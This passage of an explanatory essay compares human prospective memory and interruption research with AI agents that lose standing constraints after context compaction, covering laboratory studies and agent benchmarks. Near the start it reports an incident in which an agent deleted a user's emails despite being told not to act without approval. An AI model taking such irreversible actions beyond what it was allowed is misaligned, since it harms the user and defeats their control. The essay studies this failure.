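# Prospective memory and interruption research, and AI agents that forget early constraints

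## What prospective memory is, and where an AI agent keeps its instructions

Prospective memory is remembering to carry out an intended action later, when nobody prompts you to recall it. Psychologists have studied it in earnest since about 1990, and researchers in aviation and medicine are interested in it because a forgotten step can be fatal. In 2026 several groups of computer scientists applied the term to AI agents, which are language models that work through long tasks on their own. These agents also sometimes fail to act on instructions they received earlier.

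Dismukes's NASA review of the human research, *Remembrance of Things Future*, describes an airline crew that set the wing flaps for takeoff, taxied out, turned back for a repair, then taxied out again and took off with the flaps unset. Everyone on board died. The AI Incident Database describes a similar failure by an AI agent, in which nobody was hurt (*Incident 1542*). Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting without waiting. By Yue's account, which Willison (2026) reproduced, the software had shortened the agent's history and lost the instruction.

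The crew knew about the flaps because they had set them on the first trip out, and the agent had Yue's sentence in its text when it started. In both cases, other work came up before it was time to act.

### Knowing what to do and doing it

Retrospective memory, the more familiar kind, is memory for past facts or events, including what an instruction said. Another of Dismukes's examples shows how it differs from prospective memory. A university professor sets out on a Sunday to buy milk, lets her mind wander, and arrives at work instead. She decides to pick up some papers and buy the milk on the way home, but forgets again and realises it only when her husband asks where the milk is. Her retrospective memory was fine, since his question was enough to remind her of the errand, but her prospective memory failed because she didn't think of the errand on the road without a prompt.

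The psychologists who built the field's main experiment see the lack of a prompt as the critical difference between prospective and retrospective memory. In a test of retrospective memory, somebody asks what was on the list, and the question sets off a search. A deferred intention is an action that someone has decided on but cannot carry out yet. Einstein, McDaniel and colleagues point out in *Forgetting of Intentions in Demanding Situations Is Rapid* that nobody else requests a search when the moment to act arrives. The person has to remember, unprompted, that there is something to recall.

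Dismukes divides the process into three stages: encoding, retention and retrieval. In encoding, the person forms the intention, with at least a rough idea of when to act on it. During retention, the person attends to the ongoing task (the work that occupies them while the intention waits), and the intention usually drops out of awareness because few people can keep it in mind all day. In retrieval, the intention has to come back to mind while there is still time to act. That window may be short, as when you mean to return a library book on tomorrow's walk to work, or long, as when you can return it any time before it is due at the end of the month. So a person can know an instruction perfectly and still not act on it, because nothing brings it to mind in time. People sometimes forget the intention's content, as when they walk into a room and can't think why they came, but Dismukes considers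 this failure rarer.

In *Effects of Material and Non-Material Rewards on Remembering to Do Things*, Brandimonte and Ferrante (2015) had students in Naples sort Italian verbs into regular and irregular ones on a computer, in three blocks. At the end of each block, the students were supposed to go and sign a form on a table out of sight. When asked afterwards, every student could say what they were supposed to do and when. Yet students offered one euro for signing did so only 1.7 times out of three on average, compared with 2.8 times for those offered no reward. All who missed a signature said they forgot.

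That last part is open to some doubt. Only people who signed all three times received the euro, so anyone who missed the first form had nothing left to earn, and some may have told the experimenter "I forgot" to be polite. The unpaid group provides cleaner evidence, and its members missed few signatures.

### The laboratory task

Before 1990, the few studies of prospective memory mostly used errands. An experimenter might ask participants for a reminder about a telephone call at the end of the session. This gave only one success or failure per person and left the experimenter little to vary. *Normal Aging and Prospective Memory* (Einstein and McDaniel, 1990) replaced the errand with a task that researchers could repeat many times under controlled conditions. Variations on that task have dominated the field since.

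The participant first gets an ongoing task at a computer. In the 1990 study this was recalling short lists of words; in later versions participants often rate how pleasant each word is. The experimenter also tells the participant to press a particular key whenever a certain word, such as "dog", appears, and then doesn't mention the key again. By Dismukes's account, five to ten minutes typically pass before the first target word. After that, "dog" reappears at gaps of anything from less than a minute to several minutes. The word is the cue, the general term for an event, object, time or piece of text that signals that it is time for an intended action.

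The score is the share of targets at which the participant presses the key, so pressing it at six of eight targets scores 75%. Participants miss some or many of the targets, but when the experimenter questions them at the end, they have little difficulty saying what they were supposed to do and when.

In two experiments, Einstein and McDaniel tested whether old people are especially bad at prospective memory. They gave young and old participants the key-press task and three tests of retrospective memory (short-term memory, free recall and recognition). The old participants did worse than the young on the retrospective tests but not on the prospective one, and scores on the two kinds of test were not reliably related. Participants did better on the key-press task when they had an external aid and when the target word was unfamiliar.

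The age result has not held up as a general rule. In *Poorer event-based compared to time-based prospective memory*, Loft, Li and colleagues (2026) had people add up household bills on a screen while chores came due in other rooms of a simulated house. In their second experiment, 20 younger adults carried out 69% of the chores and 25 older adults only 27%, but the older group recognised 76% of the chores on a multiple-choice test afterwards. This gap between what the same people knew and what they did supports separating the two kinds of memory better than a missing correlation across people does. The gap is probably a little inflated, because picking the right chore from four options is easier than recalling it.

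Psychologists classify deferred intentions by what is supposed to trigger them. An event-based intention is a plan to act when something happens, such as giving a friend a message the next time you see her. A time-based intention is a plan to act at a certain time or after a certain interval, such as taking cookies out of the oven in 20 minutes. Time-based intentions are usually harder to carry out, and the standard explanation is that seeing your friend helps remind you of the message, whereas you have to remember to check the clock yourself.

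Loft and colleagues found this usual order on an established clinical test, where 79 participants acted on 95% of the event-based cues and 78% of the time-based ones. In the simulated house, the same people completed 65% of the event-based chores and 77% of the time-based ones. The light on the washing machine in the bathroom changed colour while they were in the office with the bills, so they had to remember to go and look. An event helps only if the person notices it, so whether an intention is event-based or time-based does not by itself determine how hard it will be.

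Researchers disagree about how broadly to define prospective memory. The psychologists Kvavilashvili and Ellis would limit the term to cases where someone forms an explicit, one-off intention, which would exclude most habitual steps and interrupted tasks that nobody resumes. Dismukes includes all of these because people in every such case think of themselves as having forgotten. He also defines prospective memory by its task rather than by a single mental process, since it involves planning and attention as well as memory. The task is to form an intention, do other things, and then act at the right time without a prompt. This broader definition is more useful for comparing people with AI agents, because researchers can give an agent that task and score it without first assuming that anything inside it resembles a human mind.

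### What an agent works with

A language model takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a language model run in a loop, choosing actions, using tools and reading the results. Ordinary software called the scaffold runs the loop, supplies the tools and manages the text. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes the company's coding agent, calls this software a "harness".

In each turn of the loop, the scaffold sends the model all the text gathered so far. The model replies with a request for an action, such as opening a file, searching the web or deleting an email. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the text, and sends all of it back. This continues until the model replies with a final answer instead of another request.

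The text usually begins with a system message, in which the product's developer describes the agent's job, tools and rules. The user's messages follow, interspersed with the model's replies and whatever the tools return. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists system instructions, tools, external data and message history among the things developers have to manage in this text.

An agent's instructions are normally stored only in this text, because the model was trained beforehand and does not change while it works on somebody's inbox. If a user writes "wait for my approval", those few words are the only record of the request unless the scaffold also saves a copy and puts it back into the text later.

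A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. This limit is called the context window and is measured in tokens, which are pieces of words. Tool results, the model's reasoning and user messages accumulate until the agent reaches the limit (He, 2026, *Context engineering*). The user's messages can be a tiny part of that text. The research agent records used in *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) averaged about 100,000 tokens and 310 turns, and exactly one of those turns came from the user.

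Scaffolds keep an agent's work within the context window by compaction, which replaces the earlier history with a short summary. Compaction often runs automatically once the history passes a set size, as it does in the tool that *Automatic context compaction* (Navid, 2025) describes. The model then reads the summary instead of the original messages.

A standing constraint is an instruction that governs how a task may be done and stays in force until revoked. In the request "suggest deletions, but do not act until I tell you to", the first half is the task and the second half is a constraint that applies to the fortieth email as much as to the first. Wang and colleagues call these instructions side constraints. Their test is whether removing the instruction changes the range of acceptable behaviour but leaves the goal of the task intact. This may be why a lost constraint is hard to notice,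 since a summary that mentions only an inbox in need of tidying still seems complete. *Governance Decay* (2026), which deals specifically with safety rules, uses the term governance constraints.

An agent can break such a constraint after compaction has removed the sentence stating it, or while that sentence is still in the context window. *Governance Decay* distinguishes these cases, and the human research gives a good reason to do so. The professor remembered the milk as soon as her husband asked, but a model whose summary omits the user's instruction cannot recall it however it is questioned. The model's failure looks more like a loss of retrospective memory than a prospective lapse.

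The second situation is closer to the laboratory task, and it does occur. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, put a formatting rule and some extra work into a single prompt, so none of the text was lost. OpenAI's o4-mini followed the rule in 86.1% of cases without the extra work and in 66.7% when the prompt also contained five school arithmetic problems. The three models Mittal tested are now old, and the prompts were short, one-shot requests with no agent loop. Mittal calls the result a "functional analog" of prospective memory failure, which describes a similarity in behaviour without specifying the cause.

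*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests actual agents and resembles the human tests more closely. It gives agents 81 deferred tasks over a simulated week, some event-based and some time-based. The best agent scored 65.1% on a measure that penalizes both missed actions and actions at the wrong moment. Within months, Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached 76% in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* by storing pending intentions separately and checking new observations against them.

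These scores are evidence that agents fail at the kind of task people fail at, but not that they fail for the same reasons. There is at least one large difference. The scaffold gives the model the whole text at every step, so the model can always read any instruction still in it, whereas the professor had no note in front of her as she drove. People write such notes when they don't trust their memory, and the 1990 experiments found that external aids help. Is an agent's loss of an early constraint the same kind of failure as the crew's forgotten flaps, and do the same remedies work for it?

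## Remembering without being asked: cues and monitoring

When nobody mentions the milk, something else has to remind the professor of it as she drives past the shop. Psychologists have two main accounts of how this happens. In one, she must already be spending some attention on the errand when the shop comes into view. In the other, seeing the shop can be enough. If the first account is right, people who must not forget something should watch more closely for the moment to act, whereas if the second is right, they should choose a better cue.

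### Attention, or the cue itself

The psychologist Rebekah Smith developed the attention account. In the experiments behind it, reported in *The Cost of Remembering to Remember in Event-Based Prospective Memory* (Smith, 2003), people did a lexical decision task, judging whether strings of letters were words. Half of them did only that. The others had also learned six target words and had to press a particular key whenever one appeared. The people with target words made their word judgements more slowly, and those who slowed down most were also the best at remembering to press the key.

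Psychologists call this slowing a cost, and they usually take it as a sign of monitoring, or deliberately watching for a cue. Monitoring draws on the same limited attention as the word judgements, so people do both less well when they do them together. Smith goes further in the preparatory attentional and memory processes theory, claiming that people never carry out an event-based intention without some preparation of this kind, so success always impairs the ongoing task to some extent.

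Taken literally, this means the professor would be on the lookout for milk from breakfast onwards. Smith and colleagues responded to that objection in 2007. According to *Number of cues influences the cost of remembering to remember* (Cohen et al., 2008), they held that a person need not prepare constantly after forming an intention and may not think of it at all until the time comes to act. That is much more plausible, but it doesn't explain what starts the preparation as she turns into the street with the shop, since preparation can't start itself.

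Mark McDaniel and Gilles Einstein, who built the field's standard laboratory task, proposed the rival account in 2000. In their multiprocess framework, people monitor for cues and doing so helps, but remembering can also happen through spontaneous retrieval, in which a cue brings the intention to mind when the person is not watching for it. In *Prospective memory*, Einstein and McDaniel argue against the view that monitoring is the only way to remember an intention.

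*Dual pathways to prospective remembering* (McDaniel, Umanath and colleagues, 2015) describes spontaneous retrieval as a reflexive associative process, much like ordinary association. On this account, a person forming an intention links the cue to the action. When they later give the cue their full attention, for whatever reason, the action comes to mind without a search. A cue may also seem oddly familiar or out of place, which makes the person wonder why and so remember the intention.

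### "Tortoise" and "tor"

The two accounts differ most clearly on easy cues. Smith's theory predicts slowing with every event-based intention, while the multiprocess framework predicts that some intentions cause little or no slowing. Einstein, McDaniel and colleagues (2005) tested this in *Multiple processes in prospective memory retrieval*. Participants decided whether a word belonged to a category. Some also had to press a key when they saw the word "tortoise", while others had to press it when they saw the syllable "tor", which occurs in the same word.

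A focal cue is one that the ongoing task already makes a person process. Deciding whether a tortoise is an animal requires reading the whole word and thinking of its meaning, so "tortoise" is a focal cue. The syllable "tor" is nonfocal because the task gives people no reason to notice it, even though it is in plain view. Participants whose cue was the whole word remembered to press the key more often and hardly slowed down. Those whose cue was the syllable slowed down considerably and still missed more targets. Stressing the importance of the key press increased the slowing and improved performance mainly with nonfocal cues.

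Syllables are harder to spot than whole words, but this explains only part of the original difference. In *Focal/Nonfocal Cue Effects in Prospective Memory*, Scullin, McDaniel and colleagues confirmed that syllables are harder, but found that the first letter of a word is about as easy to watch for as a whole word. They therefore repeated the comparison with a letter in place of the syllable. The letter still produced slowing more often than the word did. When people showed little or no slowing, they remembered fairly well with the word and poorly with the letter.

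The last experiment in *Multiple processes in prospective memory retrieval* tested for spontaneous retrieval more directly. Participants set the intention aside for a while and made lexical decisions as fast as they could. They had no reason to monitor for the target words, yet they slowed down on them, as if the words had brought the intention back.

Smith's side has a good reply about slowing, because Smith and colleagues found it in 2007 even with a single, easily noticed target. *Loads and loads and loads*, which reviews this evidence, lists other studies that found none. Cohen et al. found that the number of targets matters too. But a finding that people monitor for an easy cue shows only that they often do so, perhaps because an experimenter has just told them about it, not that they have to. Scullin, McDaniel and Einstein reported in 2010 that slowing shortly before a target went with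 success when the cue was nonfocal, but not when it was focal. If success depended on monitoring in both cases, slowing should have gone with success in both.

Spontaneous retrieval also requires some attention. *The effect of stress on prospective memory in robotic command and control* (2025) describes two experiments by Harrison and colleagues, who encouraged people to rely on spontaneous retrieval and then gave them a further task. A moderately demanding task did no harm, but generating random numbers disrupted retrieval, so a busy enough professor could see the shop and not think of milk.

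### What the slowing measures

All of this assumes that slowing reflects attention used to watch for cues. According to *Evidence Accumulation Modeling of Event-Based Prospective Memory* (Strickland, Loft and Heathcote, 2019), both main accounts attribute the slowing to sharing limited capacity. Since 2015, a third explanation has cast doubt on that.

In mathematical models of quick decisions, evidence for each possible answer builds up over time, and the person gives whichever answer reaches its threshold first. Someone can therefore slow down either because the evidence builds up more slowly, as you would expect if part of their attention were elsewhere, or because they have set the threshold higher to be cautious. Heathcote, Loft and Remington fitted such a model to prospective memory data in 2015 and found that the change was in the threshold.

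They concluded that people delay their ordinary answer to give the unusual one time to arrive, an explanation called delay theory. Someone who answers "word" within half a second has pressed the wrong key before noticing that the word was a target. The theory can explain the tortoise result with a single process. As Washington University in St. Louis' *A Brief Introduction* puts it, information about an easy cue builds up so fast that nobody needs to wait for it.

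McDaniel's group has tried to test this. In *Proceeding with care for successful prospective memory* (2018), Anderson, Rummel and McDaniel had some people delay their answers and others actively monitor, and compared both with the ordinary task to see what each strategy looks like in the model. In *Retrieval in prospective memory* (2019), Anderson and McDaniel tested delay theory against the multiprocess framework, and the results favoured the latter. McDaniel helped propose the multiprocess framework, so it would be good to have such tests from researchers with no stake in either theory.

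The modellers have since moved away from a pure delay theory. *Racing to Remember* (Strickland, Loft and colleagues, 2018) combined proactive control, which a person sets up before a target arrives, with reactive control, which the target itself triggers. *Prospective Memory Decision Control* (Strickland, Bowden and Loft, 2023) applied the model to people who knew in which contexts to expect a target. In those contexts, they raised the threshold for the ordinary answer and lowered it for the deferred one, and information about the target built up faster. Shared capacity explained part of the slowing, but people did not shift more capacity to the intention in contexts where they expected a target.

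So slowing is probably a mixture of caution and divided attention, and researchers can't infer the amount of monitoring directly from it. *Toward a Better Understanding of Costs in Prospective Memory* (Anderson, Strube and McDaniel, 2019) is a meta-analysis of what this slowing means. Ball et al. (2020) judge that the multiprocess framework remains the most prominent account. The evidence for spontaneous retrieval seems strong enough to rule out the claim that people must always monitor, but how much they monitor in a given case is much less certain.

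Researchers now ask less often which process people use and more often when they switch between the two. Shelton and Scullin (2017), in *The Dynamic Interplay Between Bottom-Up and Top-Down Processes Supporting Prospective Remembering*, argue that each process can lead to the other. For example, a chance reminder can start a period of monitoring, which would fill the gap in Smith's account.

People also use context to decide when to watch for a cue, which psychologists call strategic monitoring. If you have a message for a friend who is often on campus and rarely at the gym, you can look out for her on campus and stop looking at the gym. Individual experiments have had mixed results on whether this reduces missed intentions, but Peper and Ball (2023) pooled them in *Strategic monitoring improves prospective memory* and found that it does. Ball and Bugg (2018) proposed that strategic monitoring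 depends on whether the ongoing task draws attention to the context, much as spontaneous retrieval depends on whether the task draws attention to the cue.

People don't switch monitoring on and off cleanly, however. In a 2003 experiment by Guynn, people memorised short lists of words while pressing keys to follow an asterisk around the screen. On labelled trials, they also had to watch for the names of fruit. On trials without the fruit task, people followed the asterisk less well when those trials alternated with fruit trials than when they came in a block of their own. Guynn took this as a sign of two processes: a general readiness to treat things as cues, which persists, and the actual checking, which people can stop. *Is Prospective Memory Monitoring Governed by Dual Processes* (Valdez and Bugg, 2026) replicated the result with a similar task but found little support for it in a lexical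 decision task.

### What makes a cue work

This research identifies three properties of a good cue, all of which appear in *Improving children’s ability to remember intentions*, a 2023 review. The simplest is distinctiveness. If a cue stands out from its surroundings, people notice it without searching for it, which fits the 1990 finding that an unfamiliar target word works better than a familiar one.

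A strong association between the cue and the action also helps people remember. *Cue-focused and reflexive-associative processes in prospective memory retrieval* (McDaniel, Einstein and colleagues, 2004) compared cues that were related to the intended action with cues that were not. People remembered better with related cues, and when they remembered, the exact action came to mind. A second task that divided their attention did not impair remembering with these cues. Passing a dairy should therefore remind the professor of milk better than passing a church, even if she has chosen the church as her cue.

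The last is how well the cue fits what the ongoing task makes a person look at, which is the difference between "tortoise" and "tor". A distinctive cue that is closely related to the action can still fail on this count. The washing machine light in Loft and colleagues' simulated house was clear and meant exactly one thing, but people were busy with the bills in another room.

### A week of errands for language models

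*PM-Bench*, which Liu and Gabriel published in July 2026, gives AI agents a version of this problem. They adapted it from *Virtual Week*, a board game in which psychologists have people move through imaginary days and remember errands on the way. The agents have 81 deferred tasks in a week of 80 steps.

The agent's ongoing task is to read a short scene at each step, such as making breakfast, and pick one of three ways to carry on, such as pouring coffee or opening a note. It also sees a menu of actions that mixes its pending tasks with 74 decoys spread over the week, and it can choose up to eight that it thinks are due, or none. In one breakfast scene, the menu includes taking an antibiotic, finishing a form and picking up a hold, but only the antibiotic is due.

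Some cues appear in the scene itself. Others are in 11 sources of information that the agent sees only if it asks. Liu and Gabriel call these sources state channels, and they include a clock, an email inbox, a calendar and the status of a parcel. Fifteen tasks depend on a channel other than the clock. Seven tasks are announced on one day and fall due on another, and 11 updates cancel, replace or reschedule earlier instructions. Before using the week, Liu and Gabriel checked that a perfect player could complete every task on time, so a missed task can't be due to the design.

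The main score, set-F1, compares the actions the agent chose with the actions that were due. A true positive (TP) is a due action that it chose, a false positive (FP) is an action that it chose wrongly, and a false negative (FN) is a due action that it left out:

set-F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Suppose a budget note, a call and a check-in with a manager are all due. An agent that chooses the note and the call has two true positives, no false positives and one false negative, so it scores 4/5, or 80%. If it chooses the note and something irrelevant, it scores 2/(2 + 1 + 2), or 40%. If it chooses all three and four wrong actions, it scores 6/10, or 60%, so wrong actions lower the score even when the agent misses nothing. The benchmark adds up the counts over the whole week before dividing.

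Liu and Gabriel tested eight models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex, Llama 3.3 70B, two models from Mistral and three sizes of Qwen3. Each went through the week in six setups. In the first, the plain agent had no help. In the second, the agent kept a to-do ledger and rewrote it at every step. In the next three, the agent could receive periodic nudges to consider checking the channels. It chose whether to switch them on in one of these setups, and in the other two they came automatically, every 60 or every 30 simulated minutes. The nudges listed channels worth checking but not their contents. In the sixth, three assistant agents suggested what to check and what might be due, and a coordinator made the final choice. Liu and Gabriel also replayed these teams' records to create two more setups, in which the assistants voted and an action needed either a majority or all three votes.

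| Setup | Average set-F1 | False positives, all models | Channel checks, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 60.0% | 199 | 106 |
| To-do ledger | 62.8% | 134 | 118 |
| Optional nudges | 65.1% | 178 | 130 |
| Automatic nudges, 60 minutes | 56.6% | 422 | 172 |
| Automatic nudges, 30 minutes | 57.8% | 489 | 203 |
| Team with coordinator | 45.2% | 273 | 1,661 |
| Majority vote (replay) | 37.2% | 655 | 1,661 |
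| Unanimous vote (replay) | 35.3% | 279 | 1,661 |

With optional nudges, the GPT-5.4 agent scored 79.1%. The paper's abstract gives its score as 65.1%, but that is the average of all eight models in that setup, so it understates how well the best agents did.

The ranking of the setups also rests on little evidence, since each model went through the same week only once per setup. Optional nudges came first mostly because of Qwen3-8B, the smallest model, whose score rose from 42.0% to 71.9%. The other seven models averaged 62.6% with the plain agent, 64.1% with optional nudges and 65.0% with the ledger, so without Qwen3-8B the ledger comes first. GPT-5.3-Codex and Mistral Large did best with no help. Liu and Gabriel conclude that no setup is best for every model.

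The harm from automatic nudges is clearer, though it also varied by model. Every half hour, the agents got a suggestion to check something. They checked more often, about 25 times a week instead of 13, but their wrong actions rose from about 25 a week to 61. Qwen3-14B's score fell from 43.1% to 30.3%, while GPT-5.4's rose slightly. Some models seem to have taken a suggestion to check as a suggestion to act.

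Agents failed most of the tasks that depended on a channel other than the clock, such as the mailbox. Liu and Gabriel's breakdown by channel implies that plain agents completed only 4 of 120 such tasks, and agents with a ledger only 2. The ledger records what to do, but it evidently didn't make agents open the mailbox. Agents with automatic 30-minute nudges completed 15.8%, and the majority-vote replay had the highest rate, 16.7%. The clock was much easier, and plain agents completed 46.4% of the tasks that required them to check it.

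Tasks that carried over to another day were also hard. The best setup, optional nudges, completed half of them. The ledger, which one would expect to help most here, did worse than no help (37.5% against 44.6%). The gap was four tasks out of 56, so it may be chance. The ledger's design may also have contributed, since it held at most five items and identified each task by its number on the current menu, which the benchmark reshuffled every day. In one failure that Liu and Gabriel describe, GPT-5.4 carried out the action prompted by the current scene but omitted another that was also due, which it had learned about on an earlier day.

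### Noticing the moment and deciding to act

*Differential contributions of working memory and inhibitory control to prospective memory detection*, an August 2026 study of human memory, treats detecting that the moment has come and retrieving the action as separate demands, which may draw on different mental abilities. In November 2026, Bei and colleagues built a similar separation into an agent system, Pro-Memory, which handles what the user still wants separately from whether to do it now.

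The system works in four stages, starting with formation and maintenance. In formation, the model reads each new observation and records any future goal that the user's words or needs support. Each record includes any condition for acting on the goal, whether the goal is a one-off, and a reference to the passage it came from. In maintenance, the record stays on a list of pending intentions even if nobody mentions the goal again, and the system adds later changes, such as a new time, as further evidence.

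In the initiation stage, the model considers each pending intention that a new observation might affect and decides whether to act on it, wait, look something up, or remove it because somebody has fulfilled or withdrawn it. In the final stage, enactment, the system combines the resulting proposals with the actions the agent was already going to take, and a last review can drop an action but can't add one. Once the system sends a one-off action, it deletes the intention from the list.

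Bei and colleagues give the example of a user who wants an agent to share some slides once they are approved. A discussion about revisions is relevant to the slides but is no reason to send them. Ordinary memory systems for agents look up past text that resembles the present situation. This causes errors when the situation is related to a task but doesn't call for acting on it. In one run on PM-Bench, two such systems proposed a call to an insurance desk too early because something related had come up, and one proposed it again after the user had cancelled it.

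Pro-Memory was tested on PM-Bench with five models and compared with seven alternatives. The closest competitor was RWM, in which a separate memory agent monitors the work and decides when to remind the acting agent.

| Model | No added memory | RWM | Pro-Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.2% | 72.7% | 76.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.6% | 64.8% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o | 47.8% | 69.1% | 70.1% |
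| Kimi K2.5 | 51.8% | 68.5% | 76.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 42.2% | 72.2% | 70.7% |

The gain over no memory is large for every model, and it didn't come from acting more often. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, on-time completions rose from 43% to 70% of tasks, while false alarms fell from 18 to 8 over the week. By contrast, simply looking up old text raised Claude Haiku's completions from 48% to 57% but also raised false alarms from 46 to 60.

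Pro-Memory's lead over RWM is less certain. For the two Claude models, Pro-Memory received feedback from the benchmark's scorer after each simulated day, which its competitors did not. In repeated runs on three models without that feedback, its average lead over the best alternative was 1.94 points. These scores are no higher than the 79.1% that GPT-5.4 reached with optional nudges, but GPT-5.4 is a stronger model than most of those in the table, so the two studies don't show which method is better.

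Bei and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. Removing maintenance, so that no pending intention outlived the event in which it arose, lowered the score by only about two points for each Claude model. When they replaced the passages linked to each intention with the most recent passages, Claude Haiku lost more than eight points and its false alarms more than doubled. Keeping a list of things to do therefore helped less than showing the model the user's exact request when it had to decide.

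### People who watch and agents that check

The list probably has a small effect because of how PM-Bench is designed, and that design also limits the comparison with people. Dismukes (2010) points out that someone with a deferred intention is not deliberately trying to retrieve anything, whereas the agents in PM-Bench are trying to at every step. Their instructions begin with a statement that this is a test of prospective memory, and the menu then shows them their pending tasks, mixed with decoys, 80 times in a row. An agent has to judge which task is due, but it rarely has to remember unaided that there is a task. An agent given a single early instruction that is never repeated would be in a position more like the professor's, and PM-Bench scores may well overstate how well it would do.

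The hidden channels are a fairer test, because nothing in the scene shows that an email has arrived. Here the agents do resemble people, since both do badly when the ongoing task never brings them into contact with the cue. The human counterpart is the washing machine in the other room. Participants in the tortoise experiment had "tor" in front of them and failed to pick it out, whereas the text of an unread email is absent from what the model receives, so better attention to the text can't help until the agent requests the email.

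The agents also show little of the strategic monitoring that people manage. In a week with 39 tasks that depended on the clock or another channel, a plain agent checked about 13 times. The teams checked about 208 times per week, more than any other setup, but completed only 5% of the tasks that depended on channels other than the clock and did worst of the six live setups. In Smith's experiment, by contrast, the people who apparently watched hardest remembered best. The teams' poor performance must be partly due to how they made decisions, since they also missed more than half of the tasks whose cues were in plain view.

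These results can't show whether holding an intention makes an agent worse at its ongoing task, which is the central measure in the human research. PM-Bench checks only that the agent picks one of the three ways to carry on with its day, so an agent could ignore the ongoing task and lose nothing. Mittal's experiment with arithmetic problems comes closer, but it measures how the arithmetic affects adherence to the instruction, not how the instruction affects the arithmetic. Channel checks take time and money, but they don't make the agent worse at the ongoing task.

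People and agents both sometimes repeat an action because its cue reappears after they have done it. *Aftereffects and Deactivation of Completed Prospective Memory Intentions*, by Möschl, Bugg and colleagues, reviews research on whether the mind switches off an intention once it is complete. When Bei and colleagues stopped their agent system from deleting one-off intentions after use, false alarms rose with both Claude models. Having a scaffold delete completed intentions from a list is a remedy available only to agents, since people can't decide to forget.

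## Interruption, task switching and resumption

An interruption is a new task that suspends an unfinished one, which the person or agent must resume later. An example is the repair that made the airline crew turn back before takeoff. In *EEG Correlates of Cognitive Dynamics in Task Resumption After Interruptions*, Ülkü, Getzmann and colleagues (2025) list three parts of an interruption: a main task, a second task that takes attention away before the main one is complete, and the goal of returning to the main task.

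An interruption differs from a distraction in that the person intends to return to the original task. Hirsch, Moretti and colleagues (2023) point out in *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts* that someone preparing a patient's medicine only has to ignore people talking loudly nearby. If a colleague asks for help halfway through, the person has to deal with the request and then find the right place in the preparation again. A delay differs from an interruption because the person has to wait before acting but carries on with the same work in the meantime.

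### Why people forget to go back

Dodhia and Dismukes (2009), in *Interruptions create prospective memory tasks*, use the theory of prospective memory to explain why people often fail to resume interrupted tasks. An interruption leaves someone with a deferred intention, because they have to return to the first task later, usually without being told to. Unlike the professor who decided to buy milk, someone who answers the phone in the middle of a sentence rarely decides to finish the sentence afterwards. They assume they will, and they don't choose a cue. The only natural cue is the end of the call, which soon passes if another job is waiting.

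Dodhia and Dismukes had described their experiment earlier, in *A Task Interrupted Becomes a Prospective Memory Task*. Participants answered 20 blocks of 11 questions, with each block on one subject, such as arithmetic or vocabulary. Five times, a different block suddenly replaced the one they were working on. The next block in the series began 2.5 seconds after they finished the new one, as it did after any other block. They had to remember to press a key to go back to the unfinished block. Instructions and practice trials had shown them how and when to do this.

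Other groups got help at different points. Some saw a four-second message at the start of the interruption asking them to remember to return, while others saw a blank screen for as long. Some saw the words "End of interruption" at the end. Others had 8 to 12 seconds before the next block instead of 2.5, and one group got both the opening message and the longer pause. People returned more often when the message made them form a plan to do so, when the closing words gave them a clear cue, and when they had the longer pause.

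In an earlier version of the experiment, Dodhia and Dismukes found that the opening message helped only people who had the short pause afterwards. The long pause is more revealing than the message because it gave people no information. People who remembered because of it must already have known that they had left something unfinished, and needed only a free moment before the next task.

### Delays compared with interruptions

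Einstein, McDaniel and their colleagues first separated the effect of an interruption from that of a delay in 2003. In their experiment, people worked through a series of one-minute tasks. Whenever the screen turned red, they had to press a key, but only after the current task had ended. With a 40-second wait, the success rate was 80%. A 15-second interruption during the wait lowered it by about 25 percentage points. *Delaying Execution of Intentions* (McDaniel, Einstein and colleagues, 2004) describes this experiment and reports two more.

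This result was surprising enough to need replicating, because the interruption did not lengthen the wait and the interrupting task was no more related to the key press than the task it replaced. Some earlier evidence even suggested that switching tasks helps people remember, perhaps by giving them a chance to think about what else they have to do.

In the first 2004 experiment, 40 students did nine kinds of task, such as trivia questions and sums, and changed task every minute. After each red screen they had to wait 5, 15 or 40 seconds for the task to change. During some of the 40-second waits, a message told them to open a folder beside the keyboard and compare line drawings, for 10 seconds in one group and 20 in the other. The second experiment, with 48 students, used a 15-second interruption and gave half of them a reminder, a small blue dot that appeared in the corner of the display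 after the red screen and stayed until just after the moment to act.

| Group | 5-second wait | 15-second wait | 40-second wait | 40-second wait with interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 10-second interruption | 80% | 93% | 80% | 60% |
| First experiment, 20-second interruption | 85% | 85% | 90% | 73% |
| Second experiment, no reminder | 96% | 92% | 94% | 79% |
| Second experiment, blue dot | 90% | 100% | 94% | 96% |

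Across both groups in the first experiment, people remembered 85% of the time after an uninterrupted 40-second wait and 66% after an interrupted one. Neither the length of the wait nor the length of the interruption made a reliable difference. However, each person had only two interrupted waits, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of length.

People expect waiting to do more harm than it does. McDaniel and colleagues asked 34 other students to imagine that, while finishing one exam answer, they thought of a point to add to an earlier one. The students put their chance of remembering to add it at 90% if finishing took 5 seconds and 63% if it took 40. People may worry enough about long waits to keep the intention in mind, which would explain why waiting does so little harm.

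All the participants could say at the end what they were supposed to do after a red screen, so they hadn't lost the instruction. McDaniel and colleagues suggest two explanations. Switching tasks may use up attention that people need to keep the intention in mind, or completing the interrupting task may relieve a vague sense of having something left to do. Neither explanation implies that a longer interruption must be worse.

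*Breaks and task switches in prospective memory* (Einstein, McDaniel and colleagues, 2006) found that both breaks and task switches interfered with remembering. This makes the second explanation look weaker, because people have nothing to complete during a break. They do have time to rehearse, but they tended not to unless told to.

The blue dot removed the loss completely, although it reminded people only that they had a key to press, not when to press it. In the 2003 experiments, by contrast, instructions to rehearse the intention or form a specific plan did not help people whose attention was divided.

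These laboratory findings don't carry over to every kind of work. In *Prospective Memory Performance in Simulated Air Traffic Control*, Wilson, Strickland and colleagues (2019) found nearly the reverse. Performance held up well when people were interrupted but got worse when they had to keep an intention for longer. This may be because a display full of aircraft offers more cues than a screen of trivia questions, but that is a guess.

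### How a suspended goal fades

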